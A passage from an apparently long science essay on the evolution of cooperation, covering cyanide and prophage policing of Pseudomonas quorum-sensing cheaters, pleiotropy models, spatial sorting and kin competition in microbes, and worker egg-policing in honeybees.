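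### Cyanide as punishment

The cooperators may also create the private cost themselves. Quorum sensing switches on the production of hydrogen cyanide, which blocks respiration. In 2015 Meizhen Wang and colleagues proposed that cooperating cells poison LasR mutants with it. This would be policing, but it would also rely on pleiotropy, because cyanide can harm cheaters selectively only if they have lost their resistance to it along with their proteases.

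Wang's evidence came from long series of transfers on casein. Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019) recount the main result in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations*, a follow-up with Wang as senior author. Among ordinary cells, the cheaters levelled off at about 20 per cent. When the cooperators lacked either RhlR or the genes for making cyanide, the cheaters took over and the populations collapsed. Cyanide-producing cells grew more slowly and to a lower yield than cells that made none.

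Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, tested the idea directly and rejected it. They mixed LasR mutants with cooperators that either could or could not make cyanide, and the mutants did equally well with both. Yan's paper, published a few months later, reached the opposite conclusion.

| Test | Smith and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
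| Cyanide added to each strain separately | 100 micromolar slowed ordinary cells and LasR mutants equally | The dose that killed half the cells was about 470 micromolar for ordinary cells and 60 for LasR mutants |
| Activity of the resistance gene *cioA* | High even without quorum sensing; cyanide at most doubled it | With cyanide present, eight times higher in cells with working quorum sensing |
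| Cheaters started at 1 per cent among altered cooperators | Cooperators without cyanide gave cheaters no extra advantage | Among cooperators without *cioA*, cheaters reached about 50 per cent in three days, and the culture failed after day five |

The first row is the hardest to reconcile, because both groups added cyanide to similar rich broth. At 100 micromolar, Yan and colleagues found that ordinary cells survived 3.5 times as well as the mutants, while Smith and colleagues found no difference. The cyanide in Smith's test was strong enough to do harm, because a control strain without the main resistance genes grew very badly at that dose.

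Smith and colleagues also criticise the design of the 2015 study. Its cultures were well aerated, and Smith and colleagues could detect no cyanide under those conditions. A mutant without RhlR makes no cyanide, but it also makes less protease, so its populations might collapse for lack of food. Long experiments also allow other mutations to spread. But Smith and colleagues ran their own mixtures for only one to three days, and Yan's altered cooperators gave way to cheaters within a similar time, so the length of the experiments can't explain the whole disagreement.

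Yan and colleagues offer a more elaborate account of the resistance, in which poisoned cheaters give off reactive oxygen compounds and cooperators increase their resistance only when they encounter both these compounds and the quorum signal. That might let a population put off the burden of policing until cheaters appear. In support, they found that cheaters rose to a high percentage when the researchers added catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. The outcome also depends on diet. *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that cheaters and cooperators reach a stable balance when the medium contains ammonium sulfate, but that cheaters take over without it.

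In *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*, Chen, Traxler and colleagues (2025) transferred bacteria daily on casein and checked for cheaters every five days. In ordinary populations, cheaters appeared by day 20 and reached 20 to 40 per cent. In four populations without a cyanide gene, they appeared as early as day 10 and became more common, and growth soon failed. Greenberg's laboratory, which took part in the 2015 work, also ran this experiment, so it isn't an independent replication. The result makes it more likely that the cyanide genes matter over many transfers, but it doesn't show that they matter because cyanide kills cheaters.

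Even if cyanide does kill cheats, it probably did not evolve for that purpose. It also poisons competing microbes and animal hosts, which would be enough to explain why bacteria make it. Bruger and Waters (2015), in *Sharing the sandbox*, expected policing to be uncommon among bacteria, because it lowers the fitness of the cell that does it and its victims may be relatives.

### A virus in place of cyanide

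Chen and colleagues focused mainly on CI27, a natural strain that has lost its cyanide genes. In five populations, cheaters did not appear until day 20 or later and never reached 10 per cent, although the cyanide account predicts that the strain should be very vulnerable to them.

CI27 carries seven viruses in its genome, which are dormant most of the time. One of them, RC3, is far more dangerous to cells without LasR. When a CI27 *lasR* mutant grew alone, virus numbers rose sharply after about a week and most of the cells died, while CI27 with a working LasR grew steadily despite carrying the same virus.

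To test whether the virus could protect other strains, the researchers put RC3 into a cyanide-free laboratory strain. They then started 11 cultures with the virus and 11 without, each containing 10 per cent LasR mutants. All the cultures without the virus stopped growing within five transfers, while all those with it survived to the end.

This is the clearest of the *Pseudomonas* experiments because the two sets of cultures differed only in the virus. A LasR mutant bears a private cost because it loses some of its protection against RC3, though nobody yet knows how LasR provides that protection. The cost arises only where the virus is present, but CI27 isn't the only strain that carries the virus.

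The private costs don't eliminate LasR mutants in infections. Abisado and colleagues note that researchers readily isolate the mutants from patients, and that in mouse wounds they outgrew ordinary cells when the two were mixed. In ventilated patients, the mutants spread only when cells with working quorum sensing were present, as one would expect of cheaters. Elsewhere they seem to have advantages unrelated to cheating.

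### What a private cost adds to Hamilton's rule

dos Santos and colleagues worked out how much a private cost could achieve in theory. They start from the rule for a shared good, r(N − 1)b/N > c − b/N, whose right side is the net cost of contributing. If a cell that stops contributing also loses a private trait worth d offspring, that net cost falls by d:

r(N − 1)b/N > c − b/N − d

In a group of ten (N = 10) with b = 1, c = 0.6 and r = 0.2, the left side is 0.18. Without linkage, the right side is 0.5, so cheating spreads. If d is 0.4, the right side drops to 0.1 and cooperation spreads.

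In the same calculation, the cheater saves 0.5 by not contributing but receives 0.18 less from its groupmates, because they are more likely than average to be cheaters too. That leaves it 0.32 ahead. If it also loses a private trait worth 0.4, it ends up 0.08 behind.

In the strongest version of the pleiotropy argument, the private trait is essential, so cells without it leave no offspring and cooperation prevails at any level of relatedness.

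An unbreakable link to a useful private trait would preserve a harmful trait just as well, however. Cells in a group of ten might, for example, make a toxin to which they have no resistance. Each cell would lose 0.1 in fitness by making the toxin, and each cell's toxin would reduce the group's total fitness by another 0.5, shared equally (so b is −0.5). A mutant that stopped would avoid the 0.1 loss and 0.05 of self-inflicted harm and, at r = 0.2, suffer 0.09 less harm from its groupmates, for a total gain of 0.24. If it also lost a private trait worth 0.4, it would be worse off, and the toxin would persist.

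### When mutation can break the link

The more serious objection is that the link between the private and cooperative traits may not be "unbreakable". A mutation might put the private trait under separate control, and a second mutation could then remove only the cooperative trait. This rewired cheat keeps its 0.4 and is again 0.32 ahead.

dos Santos and colleagues simulated the process with 100 patches, each starting with ten cells. The cells multiplied for ten generations, then dispersed and mixed before colonising new patches, and each simulation ran for 100,000 generations. The private trait was essential, which gives linkage its best chance. As long as the link could not break, cooperation persisted at every relatedness. Once mutation could break it, cooperation survived only where Hamilton's rule already favoured it, exactly as if no linkage had been possible.

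Schuster and colleagues had reached the same conclusion a year earlier with a simpler game-theory model. Linked cooperation resists ordinary cheats when the private benefit exceeds what a strain loses by cooperating. But a strain that controls its private good separately, making it only when useful, can replace the linked strain, and cheats can then invade.

There is some evidence that bacteria do this. dos Santos and colleagues cite an evolution experiment with *P. aeruginosa* under conditions that did not favour cooperation. Some cells evolved a change in how a cooperative trait was controlled. They no longer produced it but kept the private trait that quorum sensing normally switches on with it, and they outcompeted the cooperators. So at least one such link can break during a laboratory experiment. We can't infer from this how often links break in nature, or whether the link at *dimA*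 could break at all. A single gene seems to control both traits at *dimA*, and dos Santos and colleagues accept that the two may be inseparable.

### The case for linkage

In *Pleiotropy and the low cost of individual traits promote cooperation* (2016), Mitri and Foster address the rewired cheat. A LasR mutant saves a great deal because it stops making many shared products, whereas a mutation that removes only one leaves the private traits intact but saves very little. In their experiments with *P. aeruginosa*, mutants that lacked only the protease elastase did not outcompete ordinary cells. Smith and colleagues' cyanide-free strain fits this pattern, since it grew no faster than its parent strain, although Yan and colleagues do report a cost.

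If the cost and benefit in the worked example were spread evenly over ten products, a mutant that dropped just one would have an advantage of 0.032 instead of 0.32. It would still spread in the model, but about ten times more slowly. Pleiotropy would then delay the mutant's spread, and the value of that delay depends on how long groups last before they start afresh.

Group lifetime seems to explain much of the disagreement between the models. Bentley and colleagues, in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* (2022), found that cooperation breaks down more slowly in groups with linked traits, so competition between groups favours linkage, even when mutation can undo it. The effect requires groups to last long enough for cheaters to become a threat. In dos Santos's simulations, all patches dissolved after ten generations.

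An earlier simulation by Frénoy and colleagues also favoured linkage. Cooperation declined more slowly, and sometimes persisted, when cooperative genes had more links to metabolic ones. dos Santos and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the different result. Some of Frénoy's links came from genes that overlapped on the chromosome, which mutation can't easily separate. The simulations may also have had too few generations (about 2,000) or too few individuals (about 1,000) for the right mutations to appear.

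### Does cooperation come first?

dos Santos and colleagues think the causation may run the other way, with cooperation favouring linkage. Imagine a population whose high relatedness already protects cooperation. New cheaters still arise by mutation in each patch, and although they fail in the long run, they slow the patch's growth while they last. Linked cooperators suffer less from this, because it takes two mutations instead of one to turn their descendants into viable cheats. Their patches therefore send out slightly more cells.

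In the simulations, linked cooperators became more common than unlinked ones only when relatedness and the benefit of cooperation were both high, and even then their advantage was weak. When mutations that destroyed a function were 100 times as common as mutations that created one, linked cooperators had an advantage only if relatedness and benefit were both close to their maximum.

Linkage may also be unrelated to cheaters. dos Santos and colleagues think the bacterial traits are most likely linked because the private and shared traits are useful at the same time, so switching them on together is efficient. Schuster and colleagues note that crowded *P. aeruginosa* cells secrete toxins and enzymes that burst other cells, which releases adenosine, so high density is a good time to make Nuh. They add that viruses also spread more easily at high density. Density need not be a very reliable warning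 of viruses, because a cell loses little by preparing needlessly but may die if it is unprepared.

Scott compared 315 *P. aeruginosa* genes from across the genome on three measures of pleiotropy. All were under quorum-sensing control, and earlier work had classified 41 as cooperative and 274 as private. The proteins of cooperative genes had, on average, about 65 more recorded or predicted interactions with other proteins. Cooperative genes also had two listed functions, while private genes tended to have one, and the cooperative genes were active across a range of conditions about 18 per cent wider. Only the difference in protein interactions also appeared in further sets of genes, for antibiotic resistance and iron uptake, though these sets were smaller.

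Among the quorum-sensing genes, cooperative genes are more pleiotropic than private ones, as expected if pleiotropy protects cooperation or if cooperation favours pleiotropy. Scott acknowledges that his data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The measures of pleiotropy are also indirect. Losing a gene with many listed functions wouldn't necessarily hurt the cell, and genes for secreted toxins and proteases may have more listed functions partly because more people have studied them.

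Experimental evolution could distinguish between the explanations. Dos Santos and colleagues propose growing linked cooperators at low relatedness, where kin selection no longer supports them. Linkage and cooperation should both persist if linkage stabilises cooperation, but disappear over time if cooperation favoured linkage.

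## Bacteria and amoebae on surfaces: what staying near relatives does

In dos Santos and colleagues' simulations, linking cooperation to private traits through links that could break preserved cooperation only where relatedness was already high enough to favour it. Groups of microbes can become highly related without recognising kin or starting from a single cell. If daughter cells stay where they form, each cell's neighbours are soon mostly relatives. Biologists call this limited movement population viscosity, and Hamilton suggested in 1964 that it should favour altruism. But neighbours also compete for food and space, so helping one relative may harm another.

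### How a growing colony sorts its clones

When a drop of thoroughly mixed red and green cells grows into a colony in the middle of a plate, the cells inside run out of food, and only a thin layer at the edge keeps dividing. Each stretch of edge therefore descends from a few cells, and which cells those are is a matter of chance. If the green cells along one stretch leave no daughters at the front, green cells can return there only from the side. The red cells then spread outwards as a sector of pure red.

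The speed of sorting depends on how many cells are dividing. In a simple model, n cells divide along a stretch of edge, and n daughters, each with a randomly chosen parent, take their places. Relatedness starts at zero and after t generations reaches

1 − (1 − 1/n)^t

With 10 cells, it is 0.88 after 20 generations. With 1,000 cells, it is only 0.02.

Bacteria were already known to form such sectors, but amoebae crawl and might mix faster than chance can sort them. Buttery, Jack and colleagues tested this with a single wild clone of *Dictyostelium* (*Structured growth and genetic drift raise relatedness in the social amoeba*, 2012). Some cells carried a gene for a red fluorescent protein but were otherwise identical to the rest, so kin recognition could play no part. The researchers put ten million cells in the centre of a 15-centimetre plate covered with bacteria. Clear zones formed whether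 unlabelled cells made up 50, 95 or 99 per cent of the mixture.

In the half-and-half mixture, they counted the spores of each type in ten fruiting bodies at each of four distances from the centre. Relatedness was zero at the centre and 0.36 at the edge. When they diluted the nutrients 50-fold, relatedness at the edge reached 0.68, probably because scarce food leaves fewer cells dividing there (a smaller n).

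An average of 0.36 still allows substantial mixing. It would result if every fruiting body contained the two types at 80:20, or if 36 in 100 contained only one type and the rest contained equal amounts of both.

Part of the rise comes from geometry. A 10-degree sector is 1.7 millimetres wide at 1 centimetre from the centre and 12 millimetres wide at 7 centimetres, but the area from which amoebae gather into one fruiting body doesn't grow with distance. If that area is 2 millimetres wide, it will always overlap a border near the centre, but only about one time in six near the edge.

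The relatedness values at the edge are above 0.25, the level below which the *fbxA* mutant could spread in Gilbert and colleagues' calculation, but well below those of wild fruiting bodies. Buttery and colleagues expect sorting to be stronger in nature, where food is probably scarcer and rough ground slows the amoebae, but they could not test this on smooth plates.

In the same study, a new cheater arose by accident on a plate that contained only one clone, when a cell mutated and lost the ability to form normal fruiting bodies. Sorting left its descendants in a clear zone of their own, where most of their neighbours had the same defect. However, the zone opened at a wide angle, which suggests that the mutant also grew faster than the cells around it.

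### A cheater that benefited from sorting

Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017) later found that fast growth mattered. In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*, they treated each plate of amoebae as an artificial organism and varied how it grew and how it reproduced.

To get a cheater, the researchers first mixed and transferred 12 lines of a wild clone 15 times, for about 180 generations. This produced nine clones that could not fruit, but only two of them got more than their share of the spores when mixed with the ancestor. The researchers chose the stronger cheater and started 24 plates with 1 per cent cheaters and 99 per cent ancestors.

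The researchers let the cells grow outwards from a central drop on half the plates and spread them evenly on the other half. At each transfer, they started the next plate with 16 fruiting bodies, taken either all from one spot or from 16 spots around a circle. Each of the four combinations had six plates and ran for five rounds of growth.

| Growth | Source of the next plate | Outcome for the cheaters |
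|---|---|---|
| From the centre | One spot | Did not spread |
| Spread evenly | One spot | Did not spread |
| Spread evenly | 16 spots | Increased on four of six plates |
| From the centre | 16 spots | Increased on all six plates, and by the most |

The result in the last row is surprising because growth from the centre should separate the clones and so protect the cooperators. But even when grown alone, with no cooperators to exploit, this mutant multiplied faster than its ancestor and spread across a plate more quickly. When the researchers put a drop with 10 per cent cheaters in the centre of a plate, the cheaters became much more common at the edge than in the middle. Filling a plate from a central drop takes more generations, which gives a faster-growing strain more time to increase its share. Cells that reach new ground first also take the food and block those behind them.

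Sorting therefore helps only against a cheater that depends on its victims. Inglis and colleagues suggest that physical barriers between sectors, like the separate branches of a plant, might hold back a faster-growing mutant too.

Starting the next plate from one spot seems to have controlled even this mutant, though it isn't clear why. A cheater-filled sector has few fruiting bodies, so collecting 16 of them from one spot may have meant reaching into a neighbouring sector of cooperators. It may also have been luck. If cheaters occupied 1 per cent of the circle, a random spot would miss them 99 times in 100, and would probably miss them on all six plates. The researchers acknowledge that they would need more plates to tell.

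### Shared iron in soil

Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence on spatial structure comes from how bacteria obtain iron. Most iron in the environment is insoluble, so bacteria secrete siderophores, molecules that bind iron in a form cells can absorb. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can take up the iron-bound siderophore, even if it makes none itself. *Iron acquisition strategies in pseudomonads* reports that making siderophores is a measurable burden for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* but measurably benefits the group.

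*Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil* (Luján, Gómez and Buckling, 2015) describes a related species grown in compost. Siderophore producers grew better alone than non-producers did. Non-producers could invade a population of producers when rare but could not outcompete them, so the two may coexist. Shaking the soil with water, which breaks up any patches, helped the non-producers.

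This fits the models of Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007). The models predict that cheaters do worse as they become common if differences in cooperation affect growth strongly enough and either the population is structured or cooperators increase its growth. In a structured population, cheaters that multiply in one place soon have mostly other cheaters as neighbours, which supply no iron.

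Infections show a similar difference between mixed and separate groups. Harrison, Browning and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections*, infected insects with siderophore producers, non-producers or both. Non-producers did better in mixed infections than in single-clone ones, and producers did better on their own.

### Relatives as competitors

These results leave open whether staying near relatives favours altruism overall. In 1992, Wilson and colleagues simulated females on a grid who helped their neighbours and whose offspring might settle nearby. Altruism did no better than in a fully mixed population, however far the offspring moved.

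*Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) showed mathematically why this can happen. The model has an unlimited number of patches, each with room for N breeding females. The females on a patch help each other, have many offspring and die. A fraction s of the offspring stay, while the rest move to distant patches. Native and immigrant offspring on each patch then compete for its N places. In the simplest version, reproduction is asexual.

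Let q be the average relatedness between two offspring born on the same patch. With probability 1/N they have the same mother, so their relatedness is 1. Otherwise they are related only if both mothers were born on the patch, which has probability s², and then their relatedness is again q. So

q = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)s²q

If each patch has ten females and 90 per cent of offspring stay (s = 0.9), q is about 0.37. A female's relatedness to another female's offspring is s²q, or 0.30.

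Now suppose that one female gives up 1 offspring and adds 5 to the patch, shared equally among all ten, as in the earlier ten-member example. That example needed a relatedness of only 1/9 for cooperation to spread, so 0.30 looks ample. The full account is different:

| Effect of one act of help | Change in offspring | Relatedness to helper | Value to helper's genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper's own offspring | −0.5 | 1 | −0.50 |
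| Offspring of the nine others | +4.5 | 0.30 | +1.35 |
| Offspring displaced by the 4 extra | −4 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Total | | | −0.35 |

The first two rows alone come to +0.85, and altruism would spread. The third row reverses the result. An extra offspring stays to compete on the patch with probability 0.9, and the one it displaces was born there with probability 0.9. Multiplying these by q gives 0.30 again. (The extra offspring that leave displace strangers, whose relatedness to the helper is zero.)

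Each additional offspring of a neighbour displaces, on average, an offspring just as closely related to the helper, so the benefit to neighbours cancels completely. The helper still loses half an offspring of her own, though this loss is partly offset by the room it leaves for other relatives. Helping spreads only if the helper gets back more than she gives up (b/N > c).

The proportion of offspring that stay does not affect the condition. A female's relatedness to her neighbours' offspring rises from about 0.03 when half stay to about 0.83 when 99 per cent stay, but the relatedness of the displaced offspring rises by the same amount. Taylor found the same condition for sexual species, including those in which males develop from unfertilised eggs, as in ants and bees.

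Whether the two effects cancel exactly depends on the model's assumptions, and Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, argue that they don't, even in the standard model of separate patches. But the underlying problem remains. Platt and Bever, in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation*, illustrate it with Hamilton's example of siblings in a womb, who share a fixed supply from their mother, so help for one leaves less for the others, however closely related they are. Studies of fig wasps and beetle larvae also did not find less aggression among closer relatives, which is what one would expect if competition cancels the benefit of sparing them.

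### Measuring relatedness against competitors

Another way to handle the problem is to change the reference group. Platt and Bever note that one can measure relatedness against the individuals who compete for the same places. If r is the helper's relatedness to those it helps and r_c its relatedness to the competitors they displace, its effective relatedness is

R = (r − r_c)/(1 − r_c)

This is Gilbert and colleagues' formula from the first section, with the competitors in place of the whole population. If r is 0.5 and the competitors are also related by 0.5, R is zero, and helping neighbours is no better than helping strangers. If the competitors are related by only 0.25, R is 0.25/0.75, or one third.

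Taylor's condition has the same form when rearranged. If r and r_c are both 0.30 for the offspring of neighbours, R is zero, and only the helper's own share of the benefit remains.

Local competition damages cooperation much less in almost clonal groups than in groups where sorting is incomplete. Average relatedness in Gilbert and colleagues' second set of wild fruiting bodies was 0.975, and at that value R is still 0.95 when competitors are related by 0.5. It drops sharply only when competitors are nearly as closely related as groupmates. Relatedness at the edge of Buttery and colleagues' richer plates was 0.36, and at that value competitors related by 0.18 would reduce R to 0.22.

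### An experiment with iron and two scales of competition

In nature, less movement usually raises both relatedness and local competition, so their effects are hard to separate. A 2004 experiment by Griffin and colleagues, which Platt and Bever present as a test of the theory, separated them in *P. aeruginosa*. It used a strain that makes siderophores and a mutant that doesn't make the main one, in medium where iron was hard to get.

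Each population consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of the two strains. Each tube was founded by a single clone for high relatedness or by two clones for low relatedness. The researchers also varied how the tubes competed. Under global competition, they pooled all the cultures before picking bacteria for the next round, so tubes with more growth supplied more of the bacteria. Under local competition, every tube supplied the same number, however well it had grown.

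In the ten-member example, each group of cooperators produced 140 offspring and each group of cheaters produced 100. If offspring from equal numbers of the two kinds of group are pooled, cooperators make up 140 out of 240, or 58 per cent. Taking the same number of offspring from every group lowers their share to 50 per cent, because it discards the cooperators' extra offspring. In mixed groups, cheaters still gain within each group under either procedure.

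After six rounds, cooperators did better with high relatedness than with low, and better with global competition than with local. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local, as the theory predicts. Cooperators increased only where relatedness was high and competition was global. Cheaters increased in two of the other treatments, and neither strain gained significantly in the fourth treatment. The two factors and their interaction explained 94 per cent of the variation in the cooperators' final share.

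The experiment is strong evidence that the scale of competition can determine whether cooperation spreads. The researchers set that scale themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what it is in soil or in an infected lung.

Local competition can also favour harming others. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, used a similar design to study a toxin that kills susceptible strains but not the strain that makes it. The toxin producers did better when competition was local and when two clones shared a tube.

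Their model explains both results. Suppose that making the toxin reduces growth by 1 per cent and that exposure reduces a victim's growth by 10 per cent. In single-clone tubes, selection never favours making the toxin, because all the potential victims are in other tubes. In tubes founded by two random cells, with purely local competition, selection favours it however rare the producers are, because they take over the resources their victims would have used. With global competition, those resources go to the whole population, and selection favours the toxin only if producers already make up more than about a tenth of that population.

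### How cooperation escapes local competition

Helping can spread because of when it happens. Taylor considered young that help each other just before they disperse. Suppose that ten mothers on a patch have ten offspring each, and that one of these 100 young gives up 1 offspring of its own to create 15, shared equally among them all. The helper gets back only 0.15 of an offspring. Helping still spreads, because the condition is b/N > c, where b is the number of offspring created, c is the number given up and N is the number of mothers, and 15/10 exceeds 1. The young are related because they grew up together, and they separate before they can compete.

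*Dictyostelium* comes close to this arrangement, because neighbours build the stalk together before the spores disperse. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* likewise argues that competition is less likely to cancel cooperation when dispersal comes before a stage of high relatedness.

Room to expand has a similar effect. Taylor's patches always have N places, so every extra offspring that survives takes one from another individual. Platt and Bever argue that much microbial cooperation increases the number of places. For example, siderophores and digestive enzymes make available iron and food that would otherwise have supported no cells. If this removed half of the displacement in the worked example and relatedness stayed the same, the last row would change from −1.20 to −0.60 and the total would become +0.25, so help would spread.

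Cells at the edge of a growing colony have relatives as neighbours and empty ground ahead, so cooperators there can expand without displacing each other. Empty ground also gave Inglis's fast-growing cheater its advantage.

Relatives can also keep cooperating after they leave if they travel together. Biologists call this budding dispersal, and Inglis and colleagues note that it occurs in organisms from microbes to birds. Suppose the members of a group are related by 0.5 and would have competed only with each other at home. If they settle together where half the competitors are strangers, their average relatedness to competitors falls to 0.25, and R rises from zero to one third.

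Whole patches can also compete, as the tubes did when Griffin and colleagues pooled them. A patch of cooperators may send out more migrants, spread over more ground or last longer. When cultures collapse in a closed series of tubes, as Chen and colleagues' virus-free *Pseudomonas* did, the cooperators are destroyed along with the cheaters. On a surface, bacteria from a neighbouring patch could move into the empty space, and the collapse would then remove cheaters from the population.

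This works only if the cheaters don't escape before their patch fails. They persist if they spread, on average, to at least one healthy patch from each patch they ruin. Movement between patches lets cooperators export the benefits of their help, but too much movement also carries cheaters into healthy patches.

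## Honeybees: workers that eat each other's eggs

Honeybee workers police each other by eating eggs that other workers have laid, and researchers can watch them do it. A colony is a family rather than a clone, with one queen and up to 50,000 workers, who are her daughters. Because the queen has usually mated with ten or more males, relatedness between workers averages only about 0.3, far below that of amoebae in a wild fruiting body. Yet fewer than one worker in 1,000 tries to reproduce.

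### Sons without fathers

In bees, ants and wasps, a fertilised egg has two sets of chromosomes and normally becomes a female, while an unfertilised egg has one set, from its mother, and becomes a male. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs that would grow into sons. A worker that lays eggs relies on the colony to raise her offspring and usually does little work herself.

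This way of determining sex makes relatedness uneven. A male has only one set of chromosomes to pass on, so all his daughters inherit the same genes from him, while the genes they inherit from the queen vary. If a worker carries one copy of a rare gene variant, that copy is equally likely to have come from either parent.

- Her son receives one of her two copies of the gene, so he has the variant with probability 0.5.
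- Her brother, the queen's son, can have it only if she got it from the queen (probability 0.5) and he inherited the same copy (0.5 again), which gives 0.25.
- Her full sister certainly has it if it came from their father, and has it half the time if it came from the queen, which gives 0.75. The sister's son has it with half that probability, or 0.375.
- Her half-sister has a different father and can share it only through the queen. That gives 0.25 for the half-sister and 0.125 for her son.

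If the queen has mated with n males who father equal shares of the workers, 1/n of a worker's sisters are full sisters. Her average relatedness to another worker's son is then

0.375/n + 0.125(1 − 1/n) = 0.125 + 0.25/n

When n is 2, the result equals her relatedness to a brother, which is 0.25. The last column of the table shows how many more or fewer copies of her variant the colony raises, on average, if it replaces 100 sons of other workers with 100 sons of the queen.

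| Queen's mates | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son | Change in copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +10 |

When the queen has mated with ten males, a worker gains both by laying eggs herself and by destroying other workers' eggs. The queen gains by destroying workers' eggs however often she has mated, because she is related by 0.5 to her sons and by 0.25 to her grandsons. One queen can't inspect a hive of 50,000 workers, but Ratnieks points out in *Male Production* that workers can police each other, because each additional worker who might lay is also one who might police.

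### Moving eggs with forceps

In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether honeybee workers treat queen-laid and worker-laid eggs differently. They took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one, and used forceps to place them in neighbouring drone cells, where bees raise males. They then put the comb between two frames of brood in a test colony. A grid that only workers could pass through kept the colony's queen away, so she could not have eaten the eggs. Within an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone.

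Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) report 24 trials in 20 colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained (0.7 per cent), compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45 per cent). More than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, perhaps because the handling damaged them, so the ratio of the two survival rates is the better measure. A worker-laid egg was about 1.5 per cent as likely as a queen-laid egg to survive the day.

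The experiment used transplanted eggs, and the worker-laid ones came from queenless colonies, so removal might have been less thorough under natural conditions. But a genetic study by Visscher, also from 1989, points to almost the same figure. He used queens with two copies of a recessive variant for pale body colour, mated to males without it. All of a queen's sons were therefore pale, while half of the workers' sons were dark. Corrected for the workers' pale sons, the count of dark males implies that only about 0.13 per cent of adult males were workers' sons. Workers had laid an estimated 7.3 per cent of the male eggs. On these figures, a worker's egg was about 1.6 per cent as likely to survive to adulthood as a queen's male egg.

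### Voluntary and enforced altruism

Policing on this scale explains why workers have so few adult sons, but it doesn't by itself explain why so few workers lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks report that only 0.07 per cent of 10,634 dissected workers from colonies with a queen had active ovaries, which would be about 35 workers in a hive of 50,000. When a colony loses its queen and fails to replace her, policing usually stops and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. A month after researchers removed the queens from seven colonies, 36 per cent of the workers had active ovaries.

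Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, call the restraint of workers in normal colonies "enforced altruism". Removing an egg does not punish the worker who laid it, but selection over many generations favours workers who don't lay if laying almost never produces a son and takes time away from useful work.

They also calculate how many workers should lay if nobody policed. Suppose a colony has e workers who lay and w who work. A worker who switches to laying gets 1/e of the males for herself, but the colony loses 1/w of its output. In a large colony without policing, most males would be workers' sons. That makes males count for more in the calculation than in the table above, so the model gives a worker a relatedness of 1 to her own sons and of R to both her sisters and her nephews, where R is the relatedness between workers. Switching then gains her (1 − R)/e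 and costs her 2R/w. The two are equal when the proportion of workers who lay is

(1 − R)/(1 + R)

This is 14 per cent when the queen has mated once (R = 0.75), 33 per cent when she has mated twice (R = 0.5) and 54 per cent in the honeybee (R = 0.3). In a clone it would be zero. Family relatedness is therefore enough to make many workers work, but not nearly all of them.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested the idea in the honeybee and nine species of wasp. They measured policing by how much worse worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones, and worker egg-laying by the percentage of workers with active ovaries. The table shows five of the ten species, with the model's prediction in the last column.

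| Species | R | Effectiveness of policing | Laying, with queen | Laying, without queen | Predicted without policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% | 54% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% | 32% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% | 19% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9% | 14% | 19% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% | 14% |

Across the ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94), and the result held when the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species with higher relatedness, the opposite of what would be expected if altruism were voluntary. In queenless colonies, higher relatedness went with less laying, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

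This is good evidence that policing deters laying, though it is only a correlation across ten species. Policing also tended to be more effective where relatedness was low, which makes their effects hard to separate. When a colony loses its queen, it loses policing, but it also loses her chemical signals and has no future to work for.

One unusual colony suggests that when workers refrain from laying, it is not because they see eggs being eaten. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, by Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, describes bees that went on policing after losing their queen. Even so, 12.6 per cent of the workers had active ovaries, and they laid many eggs, none of which the colony raised. These workers seem to have responded to the loss of the queen rather than to their chances of reproducing.

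### Larvae that would do better as queens

The same argument applies before a bee becomes a worker. A female larva can develop into a queen or a worker, and would usually pass on more of her genes as a queen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that if honeybee larvae could choose, 56 per cent should become queens. Only about one in 10,000 does, because adult workers control how much food the larvae get. A larva in a small worker cell gets too little to become a queen.

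In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, queens are no larger than workers and grow up in identical sealed cells, so the adults, unlike honeybee workers, can't use food to decide a larva's fate. The model predicts that 20 per cent of females should become queens when the mother has mated once, as these queens do. Up to 20 per cent do, although a colony needs only one or two new queens a year. The workers kill the surplus queens but can't stop larvae from developing into them, so the colony wastes the food used to raise them.

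Penn State's *How a genetic tug-of-war decides the fate of a honey bee* (2025) describes research that traces this conflict to a larva's own genes, examining how those from her mother and those from her father influence whether she becomes a queen or a worker. The arithmetic above suggests why the two sets might have different effects. If the queen has mated with ten males, half of the larva's sisters carry a given variant she got from her mother, but only a tenth carry one she got from her father. Becoming a queen at her sisters' expense therefore harms fewer copies of her father's variants. The study concerns larval development, so it doesn't directly explain why workers eat eggs.

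### Anarchists and other evaders

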